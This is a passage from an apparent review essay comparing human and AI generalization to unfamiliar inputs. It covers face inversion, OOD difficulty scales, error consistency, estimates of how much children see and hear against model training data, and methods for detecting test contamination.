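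The parts of a constructed task are also familiar to people, even when the combination is new. People came to the experiment already knowing colours, shapes, rows and columns, unlike the networks. Dekker and colleagues checked how much this mattered by asking people beforehand to arrange the cues by similarity. Of 476 people, 266 laid them out in a grid, and these people later did better at the grid task. But prior habits can't explain everything, because people did even better on a version that used rings and spokes in place of rows and columns, although only 8 had arranged the cues in anything like that way. On this version, 49 of 58 people generalized after the more helpful practice. Dekker and colleagues also found that a fairly simple change to the networks let them generalize much as people did, so the result for standard networks doesn't extend to networks in general.

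The invented games of ARC-AGI-3 also rely on construction. A major strength of construction, which the next method lacks, is that unfamiliarity doesn't depend on how well people perform, so they can turn out to be good or bad at something new.

### A scale of human difficulty

Xu and colleagues define how far out of distribution a picture is for people by how much harder it is for them to recognize. They used *modelvshuman*, an existing collection of pictures that people had sorted into 16 categories in a laboratory. Its makers had distorted the pictures at various strengths, using methods such as blur, noise and lower contrast. Xu and colleagues took 14 types of distortion, which gave 65 conditions (each a single type at a single strength), with four participants in each.

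The strength settings of two distortions have no common unit, so nobody can say whether a given amount of blur is more or less than a given amount of noise. The OOD score replaces the settings with a common scale:

Δ = (mean logit accuracy on distorted images − mean logit accuracy on undistorted images) / standard deviation of logit accuracy on undistorted images

The logit of an accuracy a is ln(a/(1 − a)), the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. Most people score close to the maximum on clear pictures, so their raw accuracies cluster there, and the logit spreads them into a distribution closer to a bell curve. Dividing the drop by the standard deviation measures it relative to how much people differ from one another on clear pictures.

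Suppose accuracy falls from 0.95 to 0.70 and the standard deviation is 0.5. For simplicity, let everyone's accuracy be close to the average. The logit of 0.95 is ln(19) ≈ 2.94 and the logit of 0.70 is ln(2.33) ≈ 0.85, so

Δ ≈ (0.85 − 2.94) / 0.5 ≈ −4.2

The score depends heavily on the standard deviation. In the data that Xu and colleagues used, the standard deviation was 0.28, and with that value the same fall in accuracy would give a score of −7.5. A group of people who all perform alike on clear pictures will therefore produce more extreme scores than a mixed group that loses the same accuracy, which makes scores from different groups hard to compare. A participant who gets everything right also has an infinite logit, which needs some correction.

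Xu and colleagues then looked for natural groups among the scores. They fitted mixtures of bell curves, and two standard statistical criteria both preferred a mixture of four. They call the groups regimes:

- **Reference**: undistorted pictures and very mild distortions.
- **Near-OOD**: a moderate loss of accuracy.
- **Far-OOD**: a larger loss, at a rate that varies between distortions. This group is loose, probably because few conditions fell in the range.
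- **Extreme-OOD**: accuracy at the level of guessing, which is 1 in 16. Eleven of the 65 conditions were no better than this.

They leave the extreme regime out of comparisons with models, since it tells us little if a person and a model both guess.

The scale seems to capture something about how people see. Strong blur and a filter that leaves only fine edges produce very different pictures, but at certain settings they reduce people's accuracy by about the same amount. Xu and colleagues also compared which categories people mistook for which, and found that these patterns were more alike among conditions in the same regime (effect size 0.60) than among conditions with the same type of distortion (0.16). Part of the similarity in the near regime may be due to chance, because people made few errors there.

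### Why difficulty is not novelty

Your own kitchen is hard to recognize in near darkness, although nothing in it is new. A fruit you have never seen is easy to see, describe and pick out again later if the light is good. If the OOD score covered such cases, it would put the kitchen in the far regime and the fruit in the reference regime, even though the fruit is the less familiar of the two. The data include a similar case, low contrast, which is familiar because people have looked at things in fog and at dusk all their lives.

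Sketches were one of seven conditions, out of 65 in the collection, that did not differ significantly from undistorted pictures. They only just missed the strict threshold (p ≈ 0.015 against 0.01), so there may well be a small loss. Sketches are a standard OOD test for a network trained on ImageNet photographs, but they hardly count as OOD for people on this scale. We can't tell from the score whether this is because people have seen thousands of drawings or because they are good at recognizing objects in a style that is new to them. Whether people generalize better than models depends on which explanation is right.

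Defining OOD for people as "hard for people" also makes it logically impossible for people to be robust to OOD images, because any image they handle well has a score near zero and so counts as in-distribution. Researchers therefore can't use the scale to test whether people are less brittle than models. But it is well suited to the purpose Xu and colleagues propose, which is to find images of similar human difficulty and then ask whether people and models make similar errors on them.

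A researcher studying novelty could vary familiarity and clarity separately by showing people both familiar and new objects, with and without noise. If the same level of noise hurts performance more on new objects than on familiar ones, the extra loss is better evidence that novelty has an effect. The researcher could also test whether practice helps. If people do badly because they haven't met this kind of item before, practice on other items of the same kind should help a lot, and more than it does for familiar kinds. If the picture no longer contains the information needed to identify the object, practice won't help.

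### Upside-down faces

Turning a photograph upside down removes no information from it, so any loss comes from the viewer. Yin (1969), in *Looking at Upside-Down Faces*, showed 26 volunteers pictures for three seconds each, and then pairs consisting of one old picture and one new one. They had to say which they had seen before. There were 12 pairs for each kind of picture, so guessing would give 6 errors. These were the average errors:

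| Pictures | Upright | Upside down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faces | 0.89 | 4.35 |
| Houses | 2.23 | 3.42 |
| Stick figures in motion | 2.35 | 3.27 |
| Aeroplanes | 3.65 | 3.85 |

People normally see all four kinds of picture the right way up, but faces went from the easiest to the hardest when inverted. For the other pictures, people who did well on inverted ones also tended to do well on upright ones. For faces, the half who did better on inverted ones did worse on upright ones, averaging 1.29 errors compared with 0.42 for the other half. With 26 people this is only suggestive, but we would expect it if skill with upright faces depends on a method that doesn't work on inverted ones. Consistent with this, the volunteers said they remembered upright faces by a general impression, and none reported being able to do so with inverted faces.

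Hernandez-Garcia (2020), in *Rethinking supervised learning*, uses the face inversion effect to argue against the belief that people generalize robustly out of distribution. Inverted faces are upright faces rotated by a half-turn. Although this is a simple, rigid transformation of a distribution people know, they still do badly on it. Hernandez-Garcia attributes this to people not being used to inverted faces. On this view, human vision is so robust because people have seen so much, and human transfer is limited to relatively small changes in the data. Hernandez-Garcia also gives the example of a Spanish speaker, who can apply a lot of what they know to Italian but very little to Mandarin.

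The argument refutes the idea that people can handle any simple transformation of familiar material. It also shows that a transformation that is simple for a computer is not always a small change for a person. Some theorists have generalized Shepard's law by measuring the distance between two items as the length of the shortest program that turns one item's representation into the other's. If the representations are pixels, the program for a half-turn is very short, so an inverted face would be close to an upright one. People's errors suggest that they don't represent faces this way.

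It is less clear that people can transfer only across small changes. In Yin's experiment, inversion hardly affected people's memory for aeroplanes, though they found aeroplanes hard to remember even upright. In Xu and colleagues' data, turning pictures by 90 degrees was another of the seven changes that made no significant difference to how well people named objects. People may be brittle at telling one clean-shaven man from another but robust at telling a dog from a car, which is a much coarser task. There is also evidence that people's failures follow a pattern. *How Can We Characterize Human Generalization* reviews such failures and concludes that people prefer simple ways to generalize, even when these aren't ideal. It also finds that current AI systems often generalize better than people but sometimes worse.

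### Does practice repair it?

If people struggle to recognize inverted faces because they lack experience with them, training should reduce the difficulty. Hagen, Laguesse and Rossion (2024), in *Extensive Visual Training in Adulthood Reduces an Implicit Neural Marker*, trained 28 adults for about 16 hours over two weeks to tell 30 inverted faces apart, then tested them on new faces. Participants saw one face briefly and had to find the same person among four faces photographed from another angle. Accuracy rose from 70% to 81% on inverted faces and from 87% to 88% on upright faces, shrinking the gap between them by 56%. The gap also shrank by 56% in a measure of how strongly participants' brain activity distinguished between faces while they attended to something else.

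This is fairly good evidence that practice taught people something general about inverted faces. There was no untrained group, but familiarity with the test would probably have helped with upright faces too. However, nearly half of the gap remained, and nobody knows how long the improvement lasts, because the researchers tested people only one day after the training ended. Earlier training studies had mixed results. Some found no benefit for new faces or didn't test for one, while in another the same 16-hour programme reduced the gap by 40%.

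Experience can also create an inversion effect. Diamond and Carey (1986), in *Why faces are and are not special*, argued that the effect comes from expertise. *Mechanisms of the composite face effect (CFE)* cites a finding that dog breeders show it for pictures of dogs, and *Toward a unified model of face and object recognition* adds that people develop it for other objects after enough training with them in one orientation. These findings fit the view that people, like models, become good at what they practise but not automatically at transformed versions of it.

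But lifelong experience doesn't explain everything. Duchaine, Rezlescu and colleagues (2023), in *The development of upright face perception depends on evolved orientation-specific mechanisms*, tested Claudio, a man whose head has been rotated back by almost 180 degrees since birth. Other people's faces have therefore mostly been upside down relative to his own. He should do better with upright faces, as other people do, if only experience matters, because he has seen far more of them, but better with inverted faces, which match the orientation of his own, if only an evolved mechanism matters. He detected upright and inverted faces about equally well (74.7% and 74.3%), while twenty-two people of similar age averaged 89.5% and 57.6%. When matching faces by identity, he scored 61.0% upright and 67.5% inverted, compared with 82.5% and 63.6% for the others.

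Duchaine and colleagues conclude that both experience and evolution contribute. Claudio is only one person, and he did better with upright faces on a third task, noticing flipped eyes and mouths within a face, so the balance probably varies between tasks. But decades of practice did not give him the usual skill with upright faces. Inverted faces are thus unfamiliar to most people both because they have seen few of them and because the human visual system may have evolved for upright ones. Unless evolution counts as training data, inverted faces are weaker evidence about experience than they first seemed.

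### How to score the drop

In Yin's first experiment, faces were the easiest pictures when upright, so scores on them had the most room to fall when the pictures were inverted. Any comparison of people with models has the same problem if their scores on familiar items differ. Suppose each item has four possible answers, so guessing gives 25%. People score 90% on familiar items and 72% on unfamiliar ones, and a model scores 60% and 45%.

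| Measure of loss | People | Model | Who loses more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute: familiar score minus unfamiliar score | 18 points | 15 points | People |
| Relative: absolute loss divided by familiar score | 20% | 25% | Model |
| Relative, after subtracting 25 points for guessing from the familiar score | 28% | 43% | Model |
| Factor by which the odds of a right answer fall | 3.5 | 1.8 | People |

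So the same four scores can support either the claim that people are more brittle or the claim that the model is. Absolute loss is the number of extra mistakes per hundred items, which is the measure that matters to an employer who pays for mistakes. Relative loss is the share of an ability lost after the change, which is closer to what most people mean by brittleness. If guessing gets some answers right, the version of relative loss that allows for chance is better, because unfamiliarity can't take away the points that come from guessing. The odds are on the same scale as the OOD score. A researcher could easily sort tests by OOD score and then report relative losses without noticing that the two measures can rank observers in opposite orders.

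People still did better on both kinds of item. A report of brittleness should therefore give all four scores so that readers can calculate whichever loss they need.

Where possible, it is better to remove the difference in starting level. Yin tried this in a third experiment, which compared sketches of faces with drawings of people in period costume whose faces were blank. This time the faces were harder even when upright. With nine pairs of each, inversion raised errors on faces from 1.35 to 2.69 (85% to 70% accuracy) and errors on costumes from 0.48 to 0.78 (95% to 91%). Faces lost more on every measure in the table even though they started from lower accuracy, so an easy baseline can't explain the effect. However, the costumes were very easy, and a harder set would have made the comparison more sensitive.

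### Failing on the same items

Two observers can lose the same amount and fail on completely different items. Error consistency measures how far two observers fail on the same items, beyond what their accuracies alone predict. Let observers A and B have accuracies p_A and p_B. If their errors were unrelated, the share of items on which they were both right or both wrong would be

p_exp = p_A·p_B + (1 − p_A)(1 − p_B)

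Call the share that researchers actually observe p_obs. Error consistency is

EC = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp)

It is 0 when the overlap is no more than chance and 1 when the two are right and wrong on exactly the same items.

Suppose a person gets 80 of 100 pictures right and a model gets 70. Then p_exp = 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62. If both are right on 62 pictures and both wrong on 12, p_obs is 0.74 and EC = 0.12/0.38 ≈ 0.32. Whether 0.32 is high or low depends on how well people agree with each other. Suppose a second person also gets 70 right, and the two people are both right on 66 pictures and both wrong on 16. Then p_exp is still 0.62, but p_obs is 0.82 and EC = 0.20/0.38 ≈ 0.53. The EC between the model and the first person is about 60% of the EC between the two people.

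Xu and colleagues use agreement between people as a ceiling in this way, dividing each model's agreement with people by people's agreement with each other in the same condition. They measure agreement as the average of error consistency and misclassification agreement, which is how often two observers who are both wrong give the same wrong answer, again corrected for chance. Misclassification agreement adds information because, at low contrast, people agreed closely about which pictures they could recognize but seldom made the same mistake when they were wrong.

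The ceiling, which is how much people agree with each other, falls as the pictures get harder. In the near regime, people's error consistency was about the same for every distortion, probably because any degradation makes certain pictures ambiguous. People agreed less in the far regime and hardly at all in the extreme regime. Without the ceiling for comparison, a model's low agreement with people on very degraded pictures could look like a fault in the model, even though people don't agree on those pictures either.

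The word "ceiling" is slightly misleading, though, because a model that closely tracked the average person could agree with each individual more than individuals, who all have quirks, agree with one another. The estimate is also rough, since four participants make only six pairs. Where people barely agree, dividing by a number close to zero can make a small difference between models look large.

Xu and colleagues compared 31 models from three families. Convolutional networks build up a picture from small patches, vision transformers relate all parts of it to each other more directly, and vision–language models, such as CLIP, learn from pictures with text. The ranking changed with difficulty:

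| Regime | Agreement with people, relative to agreement between people |
| --- | --- |
| Near-OOD | Vision–language models and convolutional networks above vision transformers |
| Far-OOD | Vision–language models and vision transformers above convolutional networks |

One sentence in the paper's introduction reverses the order of convolutional networks and vision transformers. That is almost certainly a mistake, because the abstract, detailed results and discussion all give the order used here.

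In the near regime, vision transformers made the least human-like errors, although they were usually more accurate than convolutional networks on clear pictures. Pooling all levels of distortion would have averaged the two rankings and could have hidden the reversal. No model family came close to the human ceiling overall.

The cause of the reversal is less clear. Xu and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks depend more on fine texture, which severe distortion destroys. But the model families also differed in their training data. The convolutional networks and most of the vision transformers had learned from the same ImageNet photographs, while the vision–language models had learned from other, much larger collections. CLIP's collection probably included many drawings and other unusual pictures. Xu and colleagues accept that training may have contributed to the reversal.

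Accuracy may also explain some of it, because error consistency can't reach 1 when two observers have different accuracies. At accuracies of 80% and 70%, they must disagree on at least 10 pictures in 100, so the highest possible value is 0.28/0.38 ≈ 0.74. If people get 60% of the pictures right and a model gets 10%, the maximum is only 0.14. Under heavy blur, people often did better than the models, and the error consistency of convolutional networks with people came close to zero. This could mean that the networks process pictures differently from people, or it could mostly reflect their failure to recognize anything. To tell these apart, researchers can report the highest value that each pair's accuracies allow, or compare models on pictures where their accuracy is close to that of people.

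## Estimating how much each side has already seen

Nobody has a record of a person's experience, but researchers can roughly estimate totals, such as how many images a child has looked at or how many words an adult has heard. All but a few of the conclusions drawn from these totals depend on what researchers choose to count.

### Children and distorted pictures

The vision models that are most robust to distorted images have usually learned from enormous collections of images. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, asked whether human robustness also comes from seeing so much. If it does, young children should be much less robust than adults, because they have seen less.

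They tested 146 children aged 4 to 15 and 9 adults. Each person saw a picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then pointed to one of 16 icons, such as a dog or a clock, with no time limit. The children did this as a game in which they trained as a spy or a safari guide, and they could stop after any block of 20 pictures. One group saw photographs with up to 35% of the pixels turned black or white. Another saw "eidolon" distortions, which shift small parts of a picture so that it looks smeared. The five models were all convolutional networks. VGG-19 and ResNeXt were trained on the 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, BiT-M on 14 million images, SWSL on 940 million and SWAG on 3.6 billion.

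These are the average accuracies on undistorted pictures and on the two stronger levels of both distortions:

| Observer | Undistorted | Distorted | Share of accuracy kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ages 4–6 | 74% | 43% | 59% |
| Ages 7–9 | 91% | 56% | 62% |
| Ages 13–15 | 95% | 64% | 67% |
| Adults | 97% | 67% | 69% |
| VGG-19 | 97% | 13% | 14% |
| ResNeXt | 99% | 28% | 28% |
| BiT-M | 99% | 51% | 52% |
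| SWSL | 100% | 49% | 49% |
| SWAG | 100% | 66% | 66% |

The youngest children kept nearly as large a share of their accuracy as adults did, and a far larger share than the two ImageNet models. Relative loss seems the fairer measure here because the youngest children's low starting score came largely from a few categories. They recognized only 36% of undistorted clocks, compared with 97% for adults, but did about as well as adults on aeroplanes.

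Huber and colleagues describe robustness as essentially in place by age five, but "mostly in place" would be safer. At the strongest level of each distortion, the youngest group kept about 40% of its accuracy and adults kept 55%, though the adult figures come from only three people per experiment. The youngest group's lead over ResNeXt in absolute accuracy also comes almost entirely from the noisy pictures. On the two stronger levels of eidolon distortion, the children scored 55% and 29%, and ResNeXt scored 50% and 26%. The researchers used only photographs that at least two adults had recognized in earlier studies, which may slightly favour people.

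The children also seemed to recognize objects the way adults do. When Huber and colleagues combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, the youngest group followed shape in 88% of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, compared with 97% for adults and 8% to 57% for the models. On noisy pictures, error consistency averaged 0.36 between people of different ages and 0.13 between people and models.

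### Counting a five-year-old's images

During a fixation, the eyes rest on one spot for a fraction of a second and take in most of what they see. Huber and colleagues therefore treat a fixation as one still image. If a five-year-old has been awake for 12 hours a day, the waking time comes to

5 × 365 × 12 × 3,600 ≈ 79 million seconds.

Children of this age make about 2.56 fixations a second when they inspect pictures, so the child has made about 200 million fixations. But a child who stares at a wall for ten seconds has hardly seen 25 different images, so Huber and colleagues also give lower counts:

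| A new image counts every | 12 waking hours a day | Huber and colleagues' figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixation | 202 million | 254 million |
| Second | 79 million | 85 million |
| 8 seconds | 10 million | 10.6 million |
| Minute | 1.3 million | 4.2 million |

Their figures are higher for two reasons. They assume 99 million waking seconds, or nearly 15 hours a day from birth. That looks too high, since they also report that babies are awake for 11.5 hours a day in their first year. And they calculate their figure for one image a minute by dividing the number of fixations by 60, which gives one image every 23 seconds.

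There is a similar choice for models. An epoch is one pass through the training set, and ResNeXt made 90 passes through ImageNet. It therefore learned from 1.28 million different images, or from 115 million if every repeat counts. The answer to whether a five-year-old has seen less than a model depends on both choices:

| Model | Different images | Images including repeats | Has the five-year-old seen fewer? |
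| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNeXt | 1.28 million | 115 million | Not by different images. Including repeats, yes, unless every fixation counts |
| BiT-M | 14 million | 420 million | By different images, only at one image per 8 seconds or slower. Including repeats, always |
| SWSL | 940 million | 978 million | Always |
| SWAG | 3.6 billion | 7.2 billion | Always |

Both sets of figures for the child give the same answers. So the claim that young children beat ImageNet models with less data holds only under some ways of counting images. *Out-of-distribution robustness* (Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann, 2021), an earlier version of the work, made this claim by comparing 50 million images for the child, one every two seconds, with 90 passes through 1.3 million images for the model. That comparison counts every repeat the model sees. If only different images count, the child has seen at least as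 many as the model, even at one a minute.

The comparison with SWAG still holds. Teenagers aged 13 to 15 scored 64% on distorted pictures, and SWAG scored 66%. The count most favourable to the model includes every fixation and uses Huber and colleagues' own higher figures. On that count, the teenagers had seen 779 million images by that age, while SWAG had learned from 3.6 billion different ones, more than four times as many. None of the other models came close to the teenagers' accuracy.

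However, a model can learn from more images than it needs to reach its accuracy. BiT-M did slightly better than SWSL after learning from 14 million different images instead of 940 million, so another network might reach SWAG's accuracy with far fewer images than SWAG used.

### Objections to the count

A child sees a continuous stream in which angle and light change slowly, and cutting it into stills may leave out what makes it useful. Huber and colleagues acknowledge this, calling their estimate a back-of-the-envelope calculation that assumes stills can measure visual experience at all. They suggest training models on video and then testing them on distorted stills.

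The computer scientist Emin Orhan has twice estimated how much visual experience networks would need to recognize objects as well as people do, with very different results. Orhan (2021), in *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need*, estimated that networks would need between a million and a billion years of natural visual experience to match people on ImageNet photographs. Orhan (2023), in *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity*, trained networks on up to 5,000 hours of video, mostly from head-mounted cameras, and this time also increased the size of the network and the sharpness of the video. The new projections were 2.3 years for ImageNet and 14.2 years for distorted and otherwise unusual pictures, on which a much larger network would then score 71%, close to the human 72%.

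These years count video running day and night, though, so 14.2 years is about 124,000 hours, which someone awake for 12 hours a day would need 28 years to see. A five-year-old has had about 22,000 waking hours. The projected network would thus need about as much experience as an adult has had, and far more than a child has had. The projection also goes 25 times beyond anything Orhan trained, in all three respects, and the best real network scored 39%. Both the 39% and the 71% depend on giving the network about 26,000 labelled photographs to learn the names of things. With only the 321 practice pictures that the human participants saw, the projection is 45%, so the projected match with people depends on how many labels one thinks people have already had. The two papers do show that the experience a network needs isn't a fixed quantity, since it fell by a factor of at least several hundred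 thousand once the network and its input could grow too.

Another objection is that people choose where to look, and tend to look where there is something to learn, while a model gets whatever images its developer collected. Huber and colleagues concede that better data may explain part of children's efficiency, and that existing networks might do as well with data of the same quality. Image counts alone therefore can't show whether children learn better or have better data.

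Young children mostly see a few particular objects, so the hundredth view of the family's one teapot may add little. Huber and colleagues give four counts partly for this reason. Their counts leave out any images the brain produces in dreams and imagination, which they suggest might act as extra training data.

### What newer vision models have changed

SWAG's average combines very different results on the two distortions. With 20% of the pixels switched, SWAG scored 96% and adults 72%. On the strongest eidolons, SWAG scored 23% and adults 55%. Noisy pictures are common on the web, whereas researchers designed eidolons for experiments. It was therefore reasonable in 2023 to suspect that large models were robust mainly to distortions they had already seen.

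Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LAION-C* with six artificial distortions that they expected to be rare even on the web. One replaces the tiles of the picture with tiny photographs of similar colour, and another replaces them with bent vertical lines. They compared 19 students with 58 models. On three distortions the best model and the best person scored about the same, although people still led on the strongest version of the vertical lines. On the other three, which cover parts of the picture or change its brightness, the best model did far better than the best person.

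Taking the best of 58 models and the best of 19 people gives the models more chances of a high score by luck. But Li, Klein and colleagues had picked distortions that were difficult for models, which works against the models. On balance, this is good evidence that people no longer have a general advantage at naming objects in strangely distorted pictures. It's less clear that the distortions were equally new to both sides, since people have seen mosaics and half-hidden objects before.

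The result leaves Huber and colleagues' finding about quantity intact. Several of the newer models were trained on about two billion images, roughly the most a 28-year-old could have seen if every fixation counts as an image. The models' errors also remained unlike people's, with error consistency between 0 and 0.4. So the question of why people need less data, if they do, has mostly replaced the 2023 question of why they are so much more robust.

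### Words heard and tokens read

Counting is easier for language, because words are already separate. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimates that a child is exposed to between 100,000 and a million words a month, or 6 to 60 million by the age of five. By twenty, the total ranges from about 30 million to 400 million, where the upper figure assumes the person also reads two or three books a week.

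Other estimates fit within these bounds. *Growing Up in a Digital World* reports day-long recordings of 84 two-year-olds, who heard about 4,000 to 34,000 adult words a day, and 17,000 on average. At those rates, a child would hear 8 to 63 million words in five years. *What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?* estimates 42 million words between the ages of one and five, based on 3,600 words an hour for 8 hours a day. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) gives 24 to 84 million by the age of twelve, and *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) gives about 350 million by college age.

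Developers count a model's reading in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 33 trillion of them for the larger of two models. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) assumes 1.3 tokens per word, which would make this about 25 trillion words. The conversion is loose, because models divide text differently. According to *Motif 3* (2026), that model's 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion if its developers had used another model's way of dividing text. But an error of 20% hardly matters here:

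| Person | Words so far | DeepSeek's larger model read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five-year-old who hears little | 6 million | 4 million times as much |
| Five-year-old who hears a lot | 60 million | 400,000 times as much |
| Well-read twenty-year-old | 400 million | 60,000 times as much |

The gap has also grown. Frank put it at three to five orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in 2023, and *Bridging the data gap between children and AI models* (Frank, 2025) puts it at three to four and sometimes as much as six. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) converts tokens into years of listening at 30,000 words a day, treating each token as a word. By this conversion, GPT-2, a model from 2019, was trained on the equivalent of 730 years of listening, and DeepSeek's model on about three million years.

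The model has seen more than the child however we count words, but the gap might nearly close if we count something other than words. Children hear language while they look at things, handle them and deal with other people. Suppose each fixation carries as much data as a 100-kilobyte photograph. A five-year-old's 200 million fixations then amount to 20 terabytes, while the model's 33 trillion tokens, at four bytes each, amount to about 130. The gap shrinks from a factor of 400,000 to a factor of six or seven. Most of those 20 terabytes probably have little to do with grammar, so this is a poor measure of linguistic experience, but it might be a better measure than word counts for a test of common sense about kitchens.

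Some learners may also learn more from each word than others do. A toddler may need to hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" the day after hearing it at the zoo. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, fitted a model to parents' reports of the words that 1,841 children could say between the ages of 8 and 36 months. In the model, the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to t^κ, where t is the child's age. If children simply accumulated experience at a steady rate, κ would be 1, and doubling the age would double the odds. The estimates of κ were between 10.6 and 13.3. At 10.6, doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 1,550.

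Frank also trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, and the models' κ stayed around 1. Some of the children's acceleration may not be learning, because parents' reports partly reflect children's growing ability to speak. The difference between children and models is still large enough to make equal word counts a doubtful measure of equal experience, since a three-year-old learns more from the same sentence than a one-year-old does. Words from different homes may also differ in value, as *Baby Scale* (2026) reports that models trained on different children's recordings vary substantially.

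### Does evolution count as training data?

All these counts start at birth. Hernandez-Garcia thinks this leaves out the most important part. He describes evolution as a pre-trained model, optimized over millions of years with natural selection as the supervisor. On this view, training a network from random settings is more like evolution than like an adult learning a new concept, and it would be misleading to say that people learn from a few examples.

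Hernandez-Garcia draws on the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who argued in 2019 that animals can do too much too soon after birth to have learned it all. Something innate must help them, and it has to pass through the genome. The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four, so it carries 2 bits, and the genome can hold at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Orhan estimates that the parts of the brain that deal with vision have about 100 trillion connections. Even at one bit per connection, a wiring diagram for those parts would need some 17,000 times the genome's capacity. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck and concludes that genes must encode compact rules for growing a brain, which may also favour general solutions over specialized ones.

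The genomic bottleneck can support either side of the dispute. People who don't want to count evolution as data can point out that a newborn inherits at most 750 megabytes, and no examples, whereas DeepSeek's model was trained on about 130 terabytes. Natural selection also accumulates information slowly, because it gets little more from each life than the number of surviving offspring, while a language model gets a correction for every token. The other side can reply that a model's parameters are also smaller than its training data, which doesn't mean the model had no training. If we measure input rather than output, evolution used the lives of countless animals.

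Huber and colleagues' 16 categories include keyboards, bicycles and aeroplanes, none of which existed when the human visual system evolved. Evolution may have prepared children for solid objects, shadows and partly hidden things, but not for these categories. Frank distinguishes two forms that such preparation could take. Infants might have core knowledge, meaning basic notions of things such as objects and agents, or only constraints on learning that lead them to acquire such notions quickly. Core knowledge is somewhat like the result of earlier training, and constraints are more like a network's architecture. Huber and colleagues lean towards constraints, arguing that there was strong selection for efficient learning because no child could collect billions of images.

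Estimates of experience affect this dispute because the less children have experienced, the more evolution has to explain. That is why *What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?*, which disputes the idea of an innate grammar, stresses the 42 million words. Orhan's projection suggests that evolution has less to explain in vision too, since it uses a network with no strong built-in assumptions, but it is only a projection.

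If evolution counts for people, the corresponding history should count for models. Engineers have spent decades trying architectures and training methods, often on the same few test collections, and keeping what worked. Language models also learn from text written by people whose brains had already evolved. Nobody has a figure for how much either of these adds to what a model has already seen.

Chollet's formula divides by the sum of priors and experience, so the result is the same whether evolution counts as one or the other, but we don't know how large evolution's contribution is. For most comparisons, it seems best to treat evolution as part of the human learner and count experience from birth. A human advantage then shows that people, as evolution made them, learn more from a lifetime of experience, but not that a blank network with the brain's learning method would do as well.

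### Checking what a model has seen

The most direct way to check whether a model has seen a particular kind of puzzle is to search its training data, as Spiesberger and colleagues did for reworded test questions. This can't be determined from a total word count, such as 25 trillion. Such a search is possible for models such as the one in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), whose 7.1 trillion tokens of pretraining text all come from publicly documented open datasets. An exact search finds copies but misses paraphrases and translations, and for a looser search, researchers have to decide what counts as similar.

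Pictures are harder to search than text. Li, Klein and colleagues searched LAION, a large web collection, for the names of common distortions and easily found blurred and noisy images like those in an older test. For their own distortions they added two indirect checks. Models trained on LAION did worse on the new pictures than on the older test, and by a standard measure of distance between sets of images, the new pictures were further from LAION than the older ones (about 70, compared with 40). But a test may be hard for reasons other than novelty, for models as for people, and the distance depends on which network describes the images, in this case a version of CLIP.

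When the training data are secret, outsiders can test the model instead. The questions in a published test often come in an arbitrary order, and a model that has never seen the file should assign that order no higher probability than a shuffled one. If researchers compare the published order with 99 random shuffles, it has a 1 in 100 chance of being the most probable without exposure. This method needs access to the model's probabilities and won't detect exposure to reworded questions. Researchers can also write new questions of the same kind and see whether the model's score falls. They should give both sets to people too, in case the new questions are harder.

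A model's reasoning sometimes reveals that it has seen a type of test before. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes such a case from the foundation's earlier puzzles, which people see as coloured grids and models receive as numbers. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred in its reasoning to green as 3 and magenta as 6, which is the correct code, although the prompt had mentioned neither the code nor the name of the test. ARC Prize concludes that the model's training data covered these puzzles well. The foundation suspects that developers, deliberately or not, trained leading models on huge numbers of similar puzzles, which a model can generate, solve and check by itself.

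The colour code is strong evidence that the model had seen the puzzle format. It is much weaker evidence of training on millions of similar puzzles, because the public examples and web discussions of them also contain the code. It doesn't show that the model had seen the secret test items. The absence of such a trace is even weaker evidence that a model had less exposure, since a model that leaves no trace may have had just as much.

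### Why adults can't have the same check

There is no searchable record of everything an adult has seen. The closest records cover only part of what very young children saw. In SAYCam, one of the collections that Orhan used, three children wore head cameras for an hour or two a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. The recordings come to about 166 hours per child, which is less than 2% of what each child saw in that period, assuming 12 waking hours a day.

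Researchers can ask adults whether they have seen a puzzle before, but people may use an idea without remembering where they learned it. Like a model, a person may reveal something that only prior exposure could explain, such as the puzzle's name, but many people with the same exposure won't. Comparing performance on published and newly written items works for people too, though it only detects exposure to the published items themselves. Someone who has done hundreds of similar puzzles will do equally well on both sets, and so will someone who has done none but is good at them.

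## Giving people and machines the same experience

Estimates of past experience are rough, so some researchers control experience instead. They train a model on part of what a child saw and heard, raise an animal in surroundings they designed, or teach people and models something new to both. In the earlier example, people scored 85 on some puzzles and a model scored 60, but the score of a model with a human's past experience was unknown. Training a model on a child's input is the most direct attempt to find that score.

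### One child's sights and words

In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 61 hours of head-camera video from one of the three SAYCam children, known as S. The network has one part for images and one for words. It learns to give similar internal codes to a video frame and the words someone spoke at that moment, and different codes to frames and words from different moments. Psychologists call this strategy cross-situational learning. A child who often hears "ball" when a ball is among the things in view can gradually work out what the word means.

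The network got a word and four frames from S's videos and had to pick the frame that matched the word. It was right 61.6% of the time, while guessing gives 25%. CLIP, which learned from a far larger collection of web data, got 66.7% on the same test. The small gap may understate the difference between the two models, because some categories, such as "floor" and "hand", are ambiguous in these frames and could limit how well any model scores.

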